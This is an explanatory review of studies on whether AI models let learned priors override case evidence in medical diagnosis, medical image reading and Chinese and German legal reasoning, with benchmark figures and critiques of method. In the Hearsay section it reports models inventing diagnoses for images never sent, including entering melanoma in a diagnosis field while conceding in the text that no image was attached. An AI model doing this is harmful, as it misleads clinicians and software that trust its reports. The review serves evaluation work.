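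mARC has only 100 questions, too few to rank models and physicians precisely. The published 95% interval for Claude 4.1 Opus, 74% to 76%, reflects variation across repeated runs on the same questions. Treating the 100 questions as a sample of all possible questions in this style widens the interval to roughly 67% to 84%. The physicians' interval is 55% to 75%. The questions had also been public since February 2025, before the release of the four models that matched the physicians, so some of those models may have seen them in training.

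mARC also lacks an ordinary version of each case. About half of its questions offer the option of seeking more information. A model that had learned to prefer this option would gain marks wherever it was correct, whether or not it had noticed the decisive detail. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians confirmed the medical content of the questions, which doesn't establish that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. They also accept that such cases are unlikely to occur in practice, so a score on mARC doesn't estimate how often a model would make this error in a clinic.

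### MedEinst and the bias trap rate

A paired counterfactual test uses two nearly identical cases that differ in one decisive detail, so that the right answer changes. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases and tested 17 models and AI agents on them, plus an agent of their own. The patients come from DDXPlus, a large set of computer-generated cases. For each case, a language model found the phrase that best separated the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, replaced it with a finding typical of the rival, and left the rest unchanged.

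One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man who smokes and has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the ordinary version he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered version he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism (a clot that has travelled to the lungs). In the paper's example, the model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both versions.

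The benchmark's main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the ordinary case's correct diagnosis to both cases ÷ pairs where it diagnoses the ordinary case correctly

GPT-5 correctly diagnosed the ordinary case in 54.3% of the 5,383 pairs, or about 2,923. In 51.9% of those pairs, or about 1,516, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. It got both cases right in about 849 pairs, or 15.8% of all pairs. In the remaining 558 or so, it changed its diagnosis for the altered case, but the new diagnosis was wrong. The 51.9% covers only the pairs in which GPT-5 got the ordinary case right, and it doesn't measure how often altered cases occur among real patients.

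Chen and colleagues also classified GPT-5's errors by how its written reasoning dealt with the decisive detail. In a little over 35% of the errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the detail. In 43% it mentioned the detail but didn't think it through, and in 22% it explained the detail away to keep its diagnosis. The paper presents the last two figures as shares of the errors in which GPT-5 mentioned the detail, but all three add up to about 100%, so they are more likely shares of all the errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the detail in nearly two thirds of its errors. GPT-5 did the classifying, and human experts checked a subset.

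The group then built an agent that checks evidence before it settles on a diagnosis. The agent uses an open model, Qwen3-32B, to list the patient's findings separately from its first guesses. It searches medical databases for facts that distinguish the candidate diagnoses, and marks a candidate down if an expected finding is missing. It also draws on notes from 853 training cases, which it prepared with corrections from GPT-5. The agent raised accuracy on ordinary cases from 40% to 69% and the share of pairs with both answers right from 12% to 24%. It lowered the bias trap rate from 43% to 34%.

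### Why the two tests disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on mARC, yet its bias trap rate on MedEinst was 61%, the second highest of all the models. The kind of evidence involved probably explains part of the difference. Anencephaly rules out a brain bleed, so a model that connects the two needs no further judgement. A past clot makes a pulmonary embolism much more likely, but a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lung may still have a collapsed lung. A doctor would want imaging to check for both, whereas MedEinst accepts only one diagnosis. In its log, the agent treats the past clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, which is medically false. Some of the repeated diagnoses may therefore be defensible first guesses.

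The low accuracy on ordinary cases also makes the trap rate harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe these cases as typical presentations, in which the learned prior points to the correct answer. But they kept only cases in which DDXPlus gave the correct diagnosis and its closest rival probabilities within half a percentage point of each other. Guessing between those two would be right about half the time, close to GPT-5's 54%, so a right answer is weak evidence that the model used the decisive detail. A model that diagnosed a collapsed lung in every young smoker with sudden chest pain would get the ordinary case right by luck and the altered case wrong, and the trap rate would count it as fixated. That model would still be neglecting the patient's history, though, and the near-tie also strengthens the test in one way. If the two diagnoses were about equally likely before the edit,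 replacing the best evidence for one with good evidence for the other should have made the second clearly more likely.

Models are unreliable at making such edits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each tried to alter 150 medical questions just enough to change the correct answer. Only 25% of the 900 attempts succeeded, and the most common failure was an edit that left the correct answer unchanged. If MedEinst included such a failed edit, a model that correctly kept its diagnosis would count as fixated.

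Chen and colleagues tried to screen out bad edits with a panel of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least two of which had to approve each altered case. All three then took the test, with trap rates of 52%, 46% and 61%. Serving on the panel probably didn't make the test harder for them. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six models judge and answer medical questions that the same models had written. Four of the six were 17 to 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top score for medical accuracy if they had answered it correctly. If the MedEinst panel had the same tendency, it favored cases that its own members could solve.

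The panel's instructions are a more serious weakness. The prompt included the intended diagnosis, and the judges had to decide whether the altered case made it plausible and likely. An altered case could meet that standard even if the original diagnosis remained more likely, so the panel's approval doesn't show that the original diagnosis had become wrong.

The best evidence that the pairs are sound is a review of 1,500 of them by four board-certified physicians, who answered seven yes-or-no questions about matters such as plausibility and whether the diagnoses were appropriate. They passed 96.1% of the pairs, with substantial agreement. That rate is inconsistent with another figure in the paper, because a pair had to pass all seven questions and only 94.3% passed one of them. If 4% of the 3,883 unreviewed pairs are faulty, that is about 155 pairs, too few to explain the 1,516 in which GPT-5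 repeated its diagnosis. However, the paper gives no physician scores on the test, so it is unclear how often a doctor would also repeat the diagnosis.

### Are stronger models more fixated?

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger priors and are therefore harder to dislodge from a first impression. Their own results support this only weakly. The trap rate counts a model as fixated when it repeats its diagnosis, but not when it switches to a different wrong one. The paper's other figures make it possible to separate these outcomes:

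| Model | Ordinary case right | Of those pairs: repeated the diagnosis | Of those pairs: altered case right | Of those pairs: another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| Evidence-checking agent | 69% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

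GPT-5 repeated its original diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two were equally likely to get the altered case right. Claude's errors were spread over more diseases. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest trap rate of any model without an agent, but it correctly diagnosed only 15% of the ordinary cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only strong model in the table to do clearly worse on altered cases. Among the three Qwen3 models, which differ mainly in size, the trap rate fell from 54% with 14 billion parameters to 43% with 32 billion, and stayed at 43% with 235 billion. The theory of stronger priors predicts that the rate would rise with size.

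The table also shows that about 70% of the agent's increase in pairs with both answers right came from better diagnosis of ordinary cases. When the agent got the ordinary case right, it also got the altered case right 35% of the time, against 29% for the model it uses.

Reasoning models also did better in a test that left the patient's details unchanged. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them.

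| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

Rejecting every listed option is harder than recognising the best one, and exam questions usually train people to pick the best available answer. No physicians took the altered version, so part of the drop may come from the format. It is therefore too strict to expect, as Bedi and colleagues do, that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions because the medical reasoning is the same. The difference between models is more informative, because they all faced the same format. The two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, and the others lost 26 to 38.

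Models may also be reluctant to reject every option. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and added the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question. On mARC, by contrast, the top reasoning models did choose to seek more information. One possible reason is that taking a history is an ordinary clinical step, whereas abstaining means giving no answer.

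### Results for newer models

The mARC and MedEinst papers cover models from 2025 and earlier, but newer models have taken similar paired tests. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, each told as a patient or parent might tell it. Stronger models were less likely to get the altered case wrong after diagnosing the ordinary one correctly. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 77% of the ordinary cases correctly and got the altered case wrong in 26% of those pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 82% correctly and also failed on 26%. GLM-5, the weakest of the five models that worked without reference texts, diagnosed 55% correctly and failed on 50%.

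Like MedEinst, the paper calls this failure rate a bias trap rate, but it counts any wrong answer on the altered case, not just a repeat of the first diagnosis. By that definition, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71% instead of 52%. GPT-5.4's 26% is much lower, but the difference can't be attributed to the newer model alone, because the cases also differ. Clinicians wrote these pairs, and the ordinary cases were easier. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, which may also have introduced biases.

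Giving models medical reference texts doesn't automatically solve the problem. Adewuyi and colleagues point out that the two cases in a pair are so similar that an ordinary search returns nearly the same passages for both. They built a search that also looks up details of the case missing from the first results, and they instructed the model to consider every clinical detail. Together, these changes lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate from 26% to 20%.

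The largest set of recent results concerns drug safety. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 467 questions, which the researchers wrote from published prescribing rules with a fixed procedure and experts reviewed. In some questions, a rule applies to the patient as described. In others, the researchers changed a fact such as age, kidney function or pregnancy, so that a rule started or stopped applying. Average accuracy was 64% on the unchanged questions and 45% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. Models trained specially for medicine averaged 38% on the changed questions, compared with 45% for general models.

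For 25 of the 28 models, accuracy was higher when the new fact triggered a warning than when it removed one. GPT-5.2 scored 63% and 43% respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 62% and 35%. Suppose a guideline advises against a drug for people over 65, and the patient's age is changed to 50. A model that has learned to associate the drug with danger may still warn against it. This error is often the safer one, but it can deny patients a treatment that suits them. The models frequently acknowledged the changed fact in their explanations but kept the old warning in their answers. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in many of GPT-5's diagnostic errors.

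The stronger models generally did better in this group too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate on both the fixed cases and the changed ones, where it scored 70%, and it was the best at withdrawing a warning, at 78%. Still, it answered both questions correctly in only 48% of the pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of options, so some of these failures may be partial errors.

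## Do models that read medical images use the image?

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns an X-ray into lists of numbers like those that represent words, and the model processes both together. The X-ray is the case evidence, but the model may be able to answer without it by applying its learned prior to the question, the answer options and any details about the patient. Researchers have tested how much the image matters by withholding it and by replacing it with another patient's. The results of withholding it are more startling, but they are easy to misread.

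### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without the pictures. They counted a response as a mirage if it described the picture without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture was missing. The frontier models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this over 60% of the time on average. Without a picture, GPT-5 wrote a formal report of a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke on the left side of a brain. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

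Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose serious illness in the images it invented. The researchers asked it 200 times each to diagnose a nonexistent skin mole, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray and tissue slide. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. This may partly reflect the training data, since people tend to publish medical images that show something wrong.

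Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined what determines the diagnosis a model invents when it has no image. His prompts asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole and stated that one image was attached, although none was. Most began with a line such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." Across 11,700 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the diagnoses varied with the stated age, sex and race. When asked about the chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 responses. For a white man of the same age, its most common answer was a collapsed lung, in 54 of 100. Claude refused every time when the prompt gave no patient details, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about a 65-year-old white man's mole.

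Vohra told the newspaper The National that the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time and refused the other 82%. The rates in his paper imply that this average combines about 48% for GPT-5.4, 4% for Claude and under 1% for Gemini, so GPT-5.4 produced roughly nine in ten of the invented diagnoses.

As Vohra notes, the experiment can't separate bias from accurate knowledge of who gets which disease. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. By Bayes' rule, a model with no image should keep its prior, so if forced to answer, it should go by such rates. But the rates don't make either diagnosis likely. The National puts sarcoidosis at 10 to 60 cases per 100,000 people and reports that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes cancerous. Even in a group with several times the average risk, most people would have something else or nothing wrong. The models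 seem to name the disease most associated with a group, which is rarely the most common disease in it.

The wording of the prompt and the format of the answer also matter. When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude stopped diagnosing melanoma and refused all 100 times, while GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would pass on the diagnosis without any sign that the image was missing.

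Distractify's *Siddharth Vohra*, a profile on an entertainment site, describes a follow-up study. Five models filled in a diagnosis in 617 of 3,000 calls that falsely stated an image was attached, and in none of the 19,350 calls that stated there was no image. If those figures are right, much of the risk comes from the false statement, which software could prevent by checking for the image file before calling the model.

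### Why assuming an image raises the score

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard benchmarks with and without the images. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and the ratio averaged 70% to 80%. The ratio is not corrected for lucky guesses. On one benchmark, which consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would still have a ratio of 71%.

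The correction matters for multiple-choice questions too. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 expert-level medical questions with images and five options each, so random guessing would score 20%. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, subtracts that 20% from both scores before dividing.

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Share kept | Share kept after subtracting chance |
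|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 49% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 49% | 31% |

Images added 40 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score of 38 without them, a far larger gain than its predecessor's. This result contradicts the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

The best evidence that benchmark questions reveal their answers comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained this model, which has 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the frontier models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can't have learned to read X-rays, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were worded. The radiologists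 had no such training. Their lower scores are a reason to distrust the benchmark, but they don't show whether the small model could replace radiologists.

A model may also score higher when it answers as if an image were present than when it is told the image is missing. In one condition, the researchers sent GPT-5.1 the questions without images or comment. In another, they added that the image was missing and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with this notice on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, the model did better without the notice in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

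Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently under the two prompts. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the facts in the question. When it assumes there is an image, it continues as it did in training, where questions came with pictures and only the right answer counted, so it can use patterns in the wording that it would not cite as reasons. The invented description probably helps too. Exam questions about a changing mole on an older man are often written to go with a picture of melanoma, so a model that describes the most likely picture will often describe the right one. It then predicts its answer from text that includes that description.

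Some of the advantage may come from memory, because public benchmarks end up in training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt was enough on its own to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The instruction to guess may simply have made GPT-5.1 more hesitant. Either way, if developers ask a model to guess as a way of finding questions that can be answered without the image, they will miss some of them.

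### Leaky questions and ignored images

A model that answers correctly without the image is getting the answer from the question's wording, its options or the model's memory of the question. This does not show that the model ignores an image when it has one. A radiologist who reads that a heavy smoker is coughing up blood may expect lung cancer before opening the scan, but will still look at it. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

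Withholding the image can also make a model seem more reliant on it than it is. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 28 points, which they took as the strongest sign of reliance on the image, but they also report that it fell largely because GPT-4o refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 lost 2 to 9 points and still scored above the average human candidate. The test therefore mostly measured how each model responds to a missing image.

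Asadi and colleagues tried to correct for leaks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since three models choosing at random would eliminate about half of five-option questions. The remaining questions are useful for studying prior override, because the text alone had led all three models to a wrong answer. With the images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 52% of the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly, so the image often corrected the answer the text suggested. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 got only 15%, less than random guessing would give. The wording probably still drew it towards wrong options even with the image, though it may also have been bad at reading microscope images.

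### Swapping the X-ray

A better way to test whether a model uses an image is to keep the question the same and supply an image that calls for a different answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems this way. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. When a system correctly answered a question about a finding, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient with the opposite finding. A system that read the images perfectly would change every answer, while one that ignored them would change none. They also substituted X-rays from other patients with the same finding, to identify systems whose answers change even when the finding does not.

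| System | Changed its correct answer when the finding was the opposite | Changed it when the finding was the same |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (receives only the image) | 60% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 54% | 22% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 54% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15% | 14% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |

The other two systems received only text and served as controls. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, and Mistral changed its answers about equally often regardless of what the new X-ray showed. The top four systems used the image, but they kept 40% to 52% of their correct answers when the new X-ray showed the opposite finding.

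Those kept answers are not good evidence of prior override. The classifier gets no question text that could suggest an answer, yet it kept 40% of its answers, not far below the 46% to 52% of the three vision-language models. It also learned from training how common each finding is, so it has a prior too, but it also misreads X-rays. Poor reading probably explains a good part of the other systems' failures as well. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

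The results for single findings are clearer evidence of fixed answers. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (filling of the lung's air spaces), but three of them changed only 2% to 6% of those about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Either those three nearly always gave the same answer to questions about atelectasis, or they could not detect its signs. An average over all findings would hide both possibilities.

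In the same study, Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers when given no image, but it changed almost half of its answers when the X-ray showed the opposite finding. The first result alone could therefore understate how much the model uses the X-ray. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, Qwen3-VL, Gemma and MedGemma never reported a finding. Gemma usually replied that there was no chest in the cat photograph.

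In one part of the benchmark, every X-ray showed the finding in the question, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 92% there, more than any of the vision-language models that used the image. On the questions that required the image, Lotfinia and colleagues compared balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases with and without the finding. The best vision-language model scored 63% and the text-only model 53%, so seeing the X-ray added 10 points.

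When the researchers blacked out the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked, the three vision-language models that used the image changed 18% to 34% of their correct answers. Blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image spot on the other side of the chest, changed 10% to 15%. The marked area mattered, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. The models may have based some of those on signs elsewhere in the X-ray, since the mask covered only one area and some findings had several. The study included none of the leading commercial models, and Google has since replaced MedGemma (*Introducing MedGemma 2*, December 2026).

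### Heat maps and average anatomy

Many medical imaging tools display a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that the model gave most weight. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared four models' maps with areas that radiologists had marked on public chest X-rays. According to a Russian-language report on the study, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), on typical cases the maps were no more accurate than a simple template of where each disease usually appears. A map that highlights the diseased area is therefore not proof that the model found the disease in the image. When the disease was somewhere unusual, two of the four models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, did locate it from the image.

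In typical cases, a model can give the right location without using the image, because the actual location is the usual one. Questions whose wording gives away the answer have the same problem. Atypical cases test whether a model uses the image, and two models passed this test, but LLaVA-Med and LLaVA failed it.

According to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, the maps also became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information from the input. Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and use the diagnosis to place the map. A map produced that way would add no support to the diagnosis. Two radiologists who reviewed the maps on 124 cases preferred MedGemma's, even though MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the marked areas. The researchers think a broader map may be more useful to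 a doctor because it shows the area around the disease.

Other heat-map results need the same comparison with average anatomy. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developer's own model attended to the right region in 90% of chest X-rays, although it answered correctly in only 61%, and presents this as evidence of genuine visual grounding. A template of average anatomy might also have scored highly, because some findings, such as an enlarged heart, are always in roughly the same place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that one classifier's map peaked in the right area for 96% of enlarged hearts at one hospital, but for only 49% of all findings there.

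In *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), GPT-4 consistently placed enlarged hearts near the centre of the image and scored well as a result. GPT-5's placements varied more and matched the real locations more closely, so some of the reliance on average anatomy may have been a weakness of older models. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), however, MedGemma's attention covered the marked areas slightly less than it covered boxes placed elsewhere. Attention is only a rough guide to what influenced an answer, while the swap and masking experiments measure that influence directly.

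### Newer models

Newer models still answer many questions correctly without the image, but they do considerably better with it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, tested models on questions about tissue slides from five benchmarks, where random guessing would score 32%. GPT-5.4 scored 68% with the images and 47% without them, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% with them and 54% without. After subtracting chance, their scores without the images were about 41% and 49% of their scores with them.

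Specialised training raised scores mainly by improving the answers a model can give without the image. On one set of questions, the pathology model Patho-R1 scored 63% with images and 48% without, while the general model it is based on scored 52% and 31%. The images added 15 points for Patho-R1 and 21 for the general model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on pathology can improve accuracy without improving the use of images. But Patho-R1 had fewer wrong answers left to correct, and adding the images reduced wrong answers by about 30% in both models, so its smaller gain does not mean that it uses images less. In one example, Patho-R1 gave the same correct answer with the right slide, an unrelated slide, a blank image and no image at all.

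Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, tested nine models on 286 questions with images from Polish specialist exams, taken by licensed doctors and dentists. The models got more useful information from the question text than from the image, and they did worse on questions that depended mainly on the image. On the questions for which human results were available, only GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed the candidates, scoring 78% to their 70% on questions with images and 87% to their 70% on questions without.

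## Do legal models apply the law that governs the case in front of them?

Legislatures amend statutes, so identical disputes can have different answers if they arose at different times. Most legal systems follow the principle of non-retroactivity, under which the law in force when the relevant events happened governs them, even if a court hears the case years later. A legal model therefore has to use the facts to determine which version of a statute applies. If it uses the version it learned best when the dates of the events require another, its learned prior has overridden the case evidence.

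Suppose a woman in China guaranteed a friend's loan in 2016, the friend defaulted in 2019, and the court decides the case in 2023. The contract does not say whether the lender must pursue the friend first. Under China's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2021, the lender must normally exhaust its remedies against the friend before it turns to the guarantor. The earlier Security Law let the lender demand payment from her at once. The Security Law governs because she signed and the friend defaulted before the Code took effect. A model that applies the Code will give the wrong answer, that the lender must pursue the friend first.

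The date a contract was signed doesn't always determine which law applies. China's Supreme People's Court has listed exceptions, such as when the new rule better protects the parties' legitimate rights or when the old law had no rule at all. If the parties were still performing an old contract when the Civil Code took effect in 2021, the Code governs disputes about performance after that date. To apply these rules correctly, a model also has to identify the relevant event in the case.

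### TALD-Bench

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether models identify the law that governs a case. Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The court had applied the Civil Code in half of them and a law that the Code replaced in the other half. Each model read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and listed the articles that should apply. The articles the court had cited served as the answer key.

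The score divides the number of articles that both the model and the court list by the number that either lists, and an article from the wrong version counts as a miss. If each lists three articles and two match, the score is 2 out of 4, or 50%, even though the model found two thirds of the right articles.

The table shows results for the nine main models, each run with a reasoning mode on or the effort set high. The middle column comes from a later experiment, in which the researchers added a reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity.

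| Model | Old law governed | Old law governed, with reminder | New law governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 42% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 47% | 84% |
| LegalOne-8B | 9% | 28% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% | 39% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8% | 34% | 79% |
| Qwen3-80B | 3% | 39% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 35% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 11% | 82% |

Every model scored at least 70% on cases governed by the Code and below 25% on cases governed by an earlier law. In 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model, the model applied the Code to an old-law case, and in at most 14% it applied an earlier law to a Code case. The high scores on Code cases are weak evidence that the models read the dates, because a model that always cited the Code would choose the right version in all of them.

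Each run used only 100 cases of each kind, and the main scores average four runs. With standard errors of 3 points or less, that is enough to establish a gap this large, but not to rank models that score within a few points of each other. The answer key is also imperfect, because two legally trained co-authors checked only about 1% of the judgments, and they checked whether the software had extracted the text correctly, not whether the court had chosen the right law. The benchmark also covers a single change in one country's law. The Code replaced nine statutes at once and generated a great deal of commentary, so a model may favor it more strongly than it would favor an obscure amendment.

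### Knowing the old law and using it

Huang and colleagues tested whether ignorance of the old law could explain these results. They showed each model 50 provisions that had changed substantially and asked whether each came from the Code or the earlier statute. The models got 88% to 100% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the transition rules, such as which law governs a contract formed before the Code and performed after it. So the models mostly knew enough to recognize that an old case falls under old law.

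The knowledge test was easier than the task, however, because models only had to recognize a provision from two options, while TALD-Bench requires them to recall its article number. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLAW*, gave ten models the text of Chinese provisions, named the version of the law, and asked for the article number. The best model was right 59% of the time, and a common error was reciting an outdated version. Some of the low scores on old-law cases may therefore reflect poor recall of old article numbers. Poor recall can't be the main cause for most models, though, because a reminder that contained no article numbers raised their scores severalfold.

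### More reasoning or a reminder

Increasing the reasoning effort rarely helped on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1% and 3% on old-law cases at every effort level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 13% and 15%. GPT-5.4 improved from 2% without reasoning to 24% at high effort, but Qwen3-30B scored 29% in its ordinary version and only 2% in its reasoning version. Models with higher scores on general tests of science, academic knowledge and coding were hardly more likely to do well on old-law cases.

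The reminder in the table was much more effective, although it contained no legal rule and no information about the case. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 50% at low and medium effort and 47% at high effort. A longer version, which also explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions, added only a few points for most models. These results suggest that the models had failed to check which law applied, and that most could often work it out once prompted. With either version of the reminder, models that did better on general reasoning tests also tended to do better on old-law cases.

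Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception. It stayed at 10% to 13% with the short reminder, depending on effort, and reached only 16% with the longer one at maximum effort. The experiment doesn't show whether it recalled the old articles poorly or relied more heavily on the Code than the other models did.

Huang and colleagues also measured how uncertain four of the models were about the next word where their reasoning mentioned a law or when it was in force. Reminders raised the uncertainty and the score in all four. The models may have settled on the Code too early and reconsidered when reminded, though greater uncertainty doesn't prove that a model weighed two statutes.

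The researchers tested the reminders only on old-law cases, so it is unclear whether reminders make models worse on new-law cases. A prompt about retroactivity might push a model towards older law whatever the dates. Results for newer models, tested without reminders, give some reason to worry about this. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12% on old-law cases and 79% on new-law cases. With low effort, it scored 41% and 69%. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 3% and 80% with reasoning off to 36% and 61% at its second-highest effort. Both models gained more on old-law cases than they lost on new-law cases, but some of the gain seems to come from citing old law more often in general. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28% to 32% on old-law cases, far better than Opus 4.6, and 67% to 72% on new-law cases. All three newer models still did better on new-law cases.

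A firm that adds such a reminder should check it on cases governed by old law and on cases governed by current law. How much weight each kind deserves depends on the firm's work. The researchers chose to have old law govern half of the TALD-Bench cases, but in practice that share falls as old disputes are resolved. Defaulting to current law is sensible only when a question contains no dates.

### Law that changed after training

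When a law changes after a model's training ends, the rule the model learned is outdated. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models with 312 questions about German statutes, which an AI model wrote and experts checked. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease. Before January 1, 2025, the objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature, but an email is now enough. A model trained before the change is likely to tell the tenant that his objection is invalid.

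In another question, the events come before the change in the law. In March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who smells of alcohol, although a judge is available to authorize it. The order is unlawful because police gained the power to order such samples themselves only in August 2017. A model that applies the current rule will answer that the order is lawful.

Prior and colleagues found that models answering from memory did very badly on legal changes made after their training. Web search did not reliably help, and on questions about past events it tended to lead models to the current text. The most effective remedy was a search system that took the date of the events from the question and retrieved only the versions in force on that date. This works well when one date decides the answer, as it did in these questions. In the guarantee case, the system would have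 to choose between 2016, 2019 and 2023 and also know the exceptions. Huang and colleagues argue for this reason that filtering by date cannot solve the problem alone.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how predictions of court judgments respond when the statute changes. It defines 31 types of revision, such as widening an offence, adding a condition or changing the sentence, and compares each model's prediction before and after the revision. The five models tested were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same, but a model that ignored every revision would also pass all of those tests. The five models often failed when the outcome should have changed. Language models adapted better only when the revision concerned the sentence.

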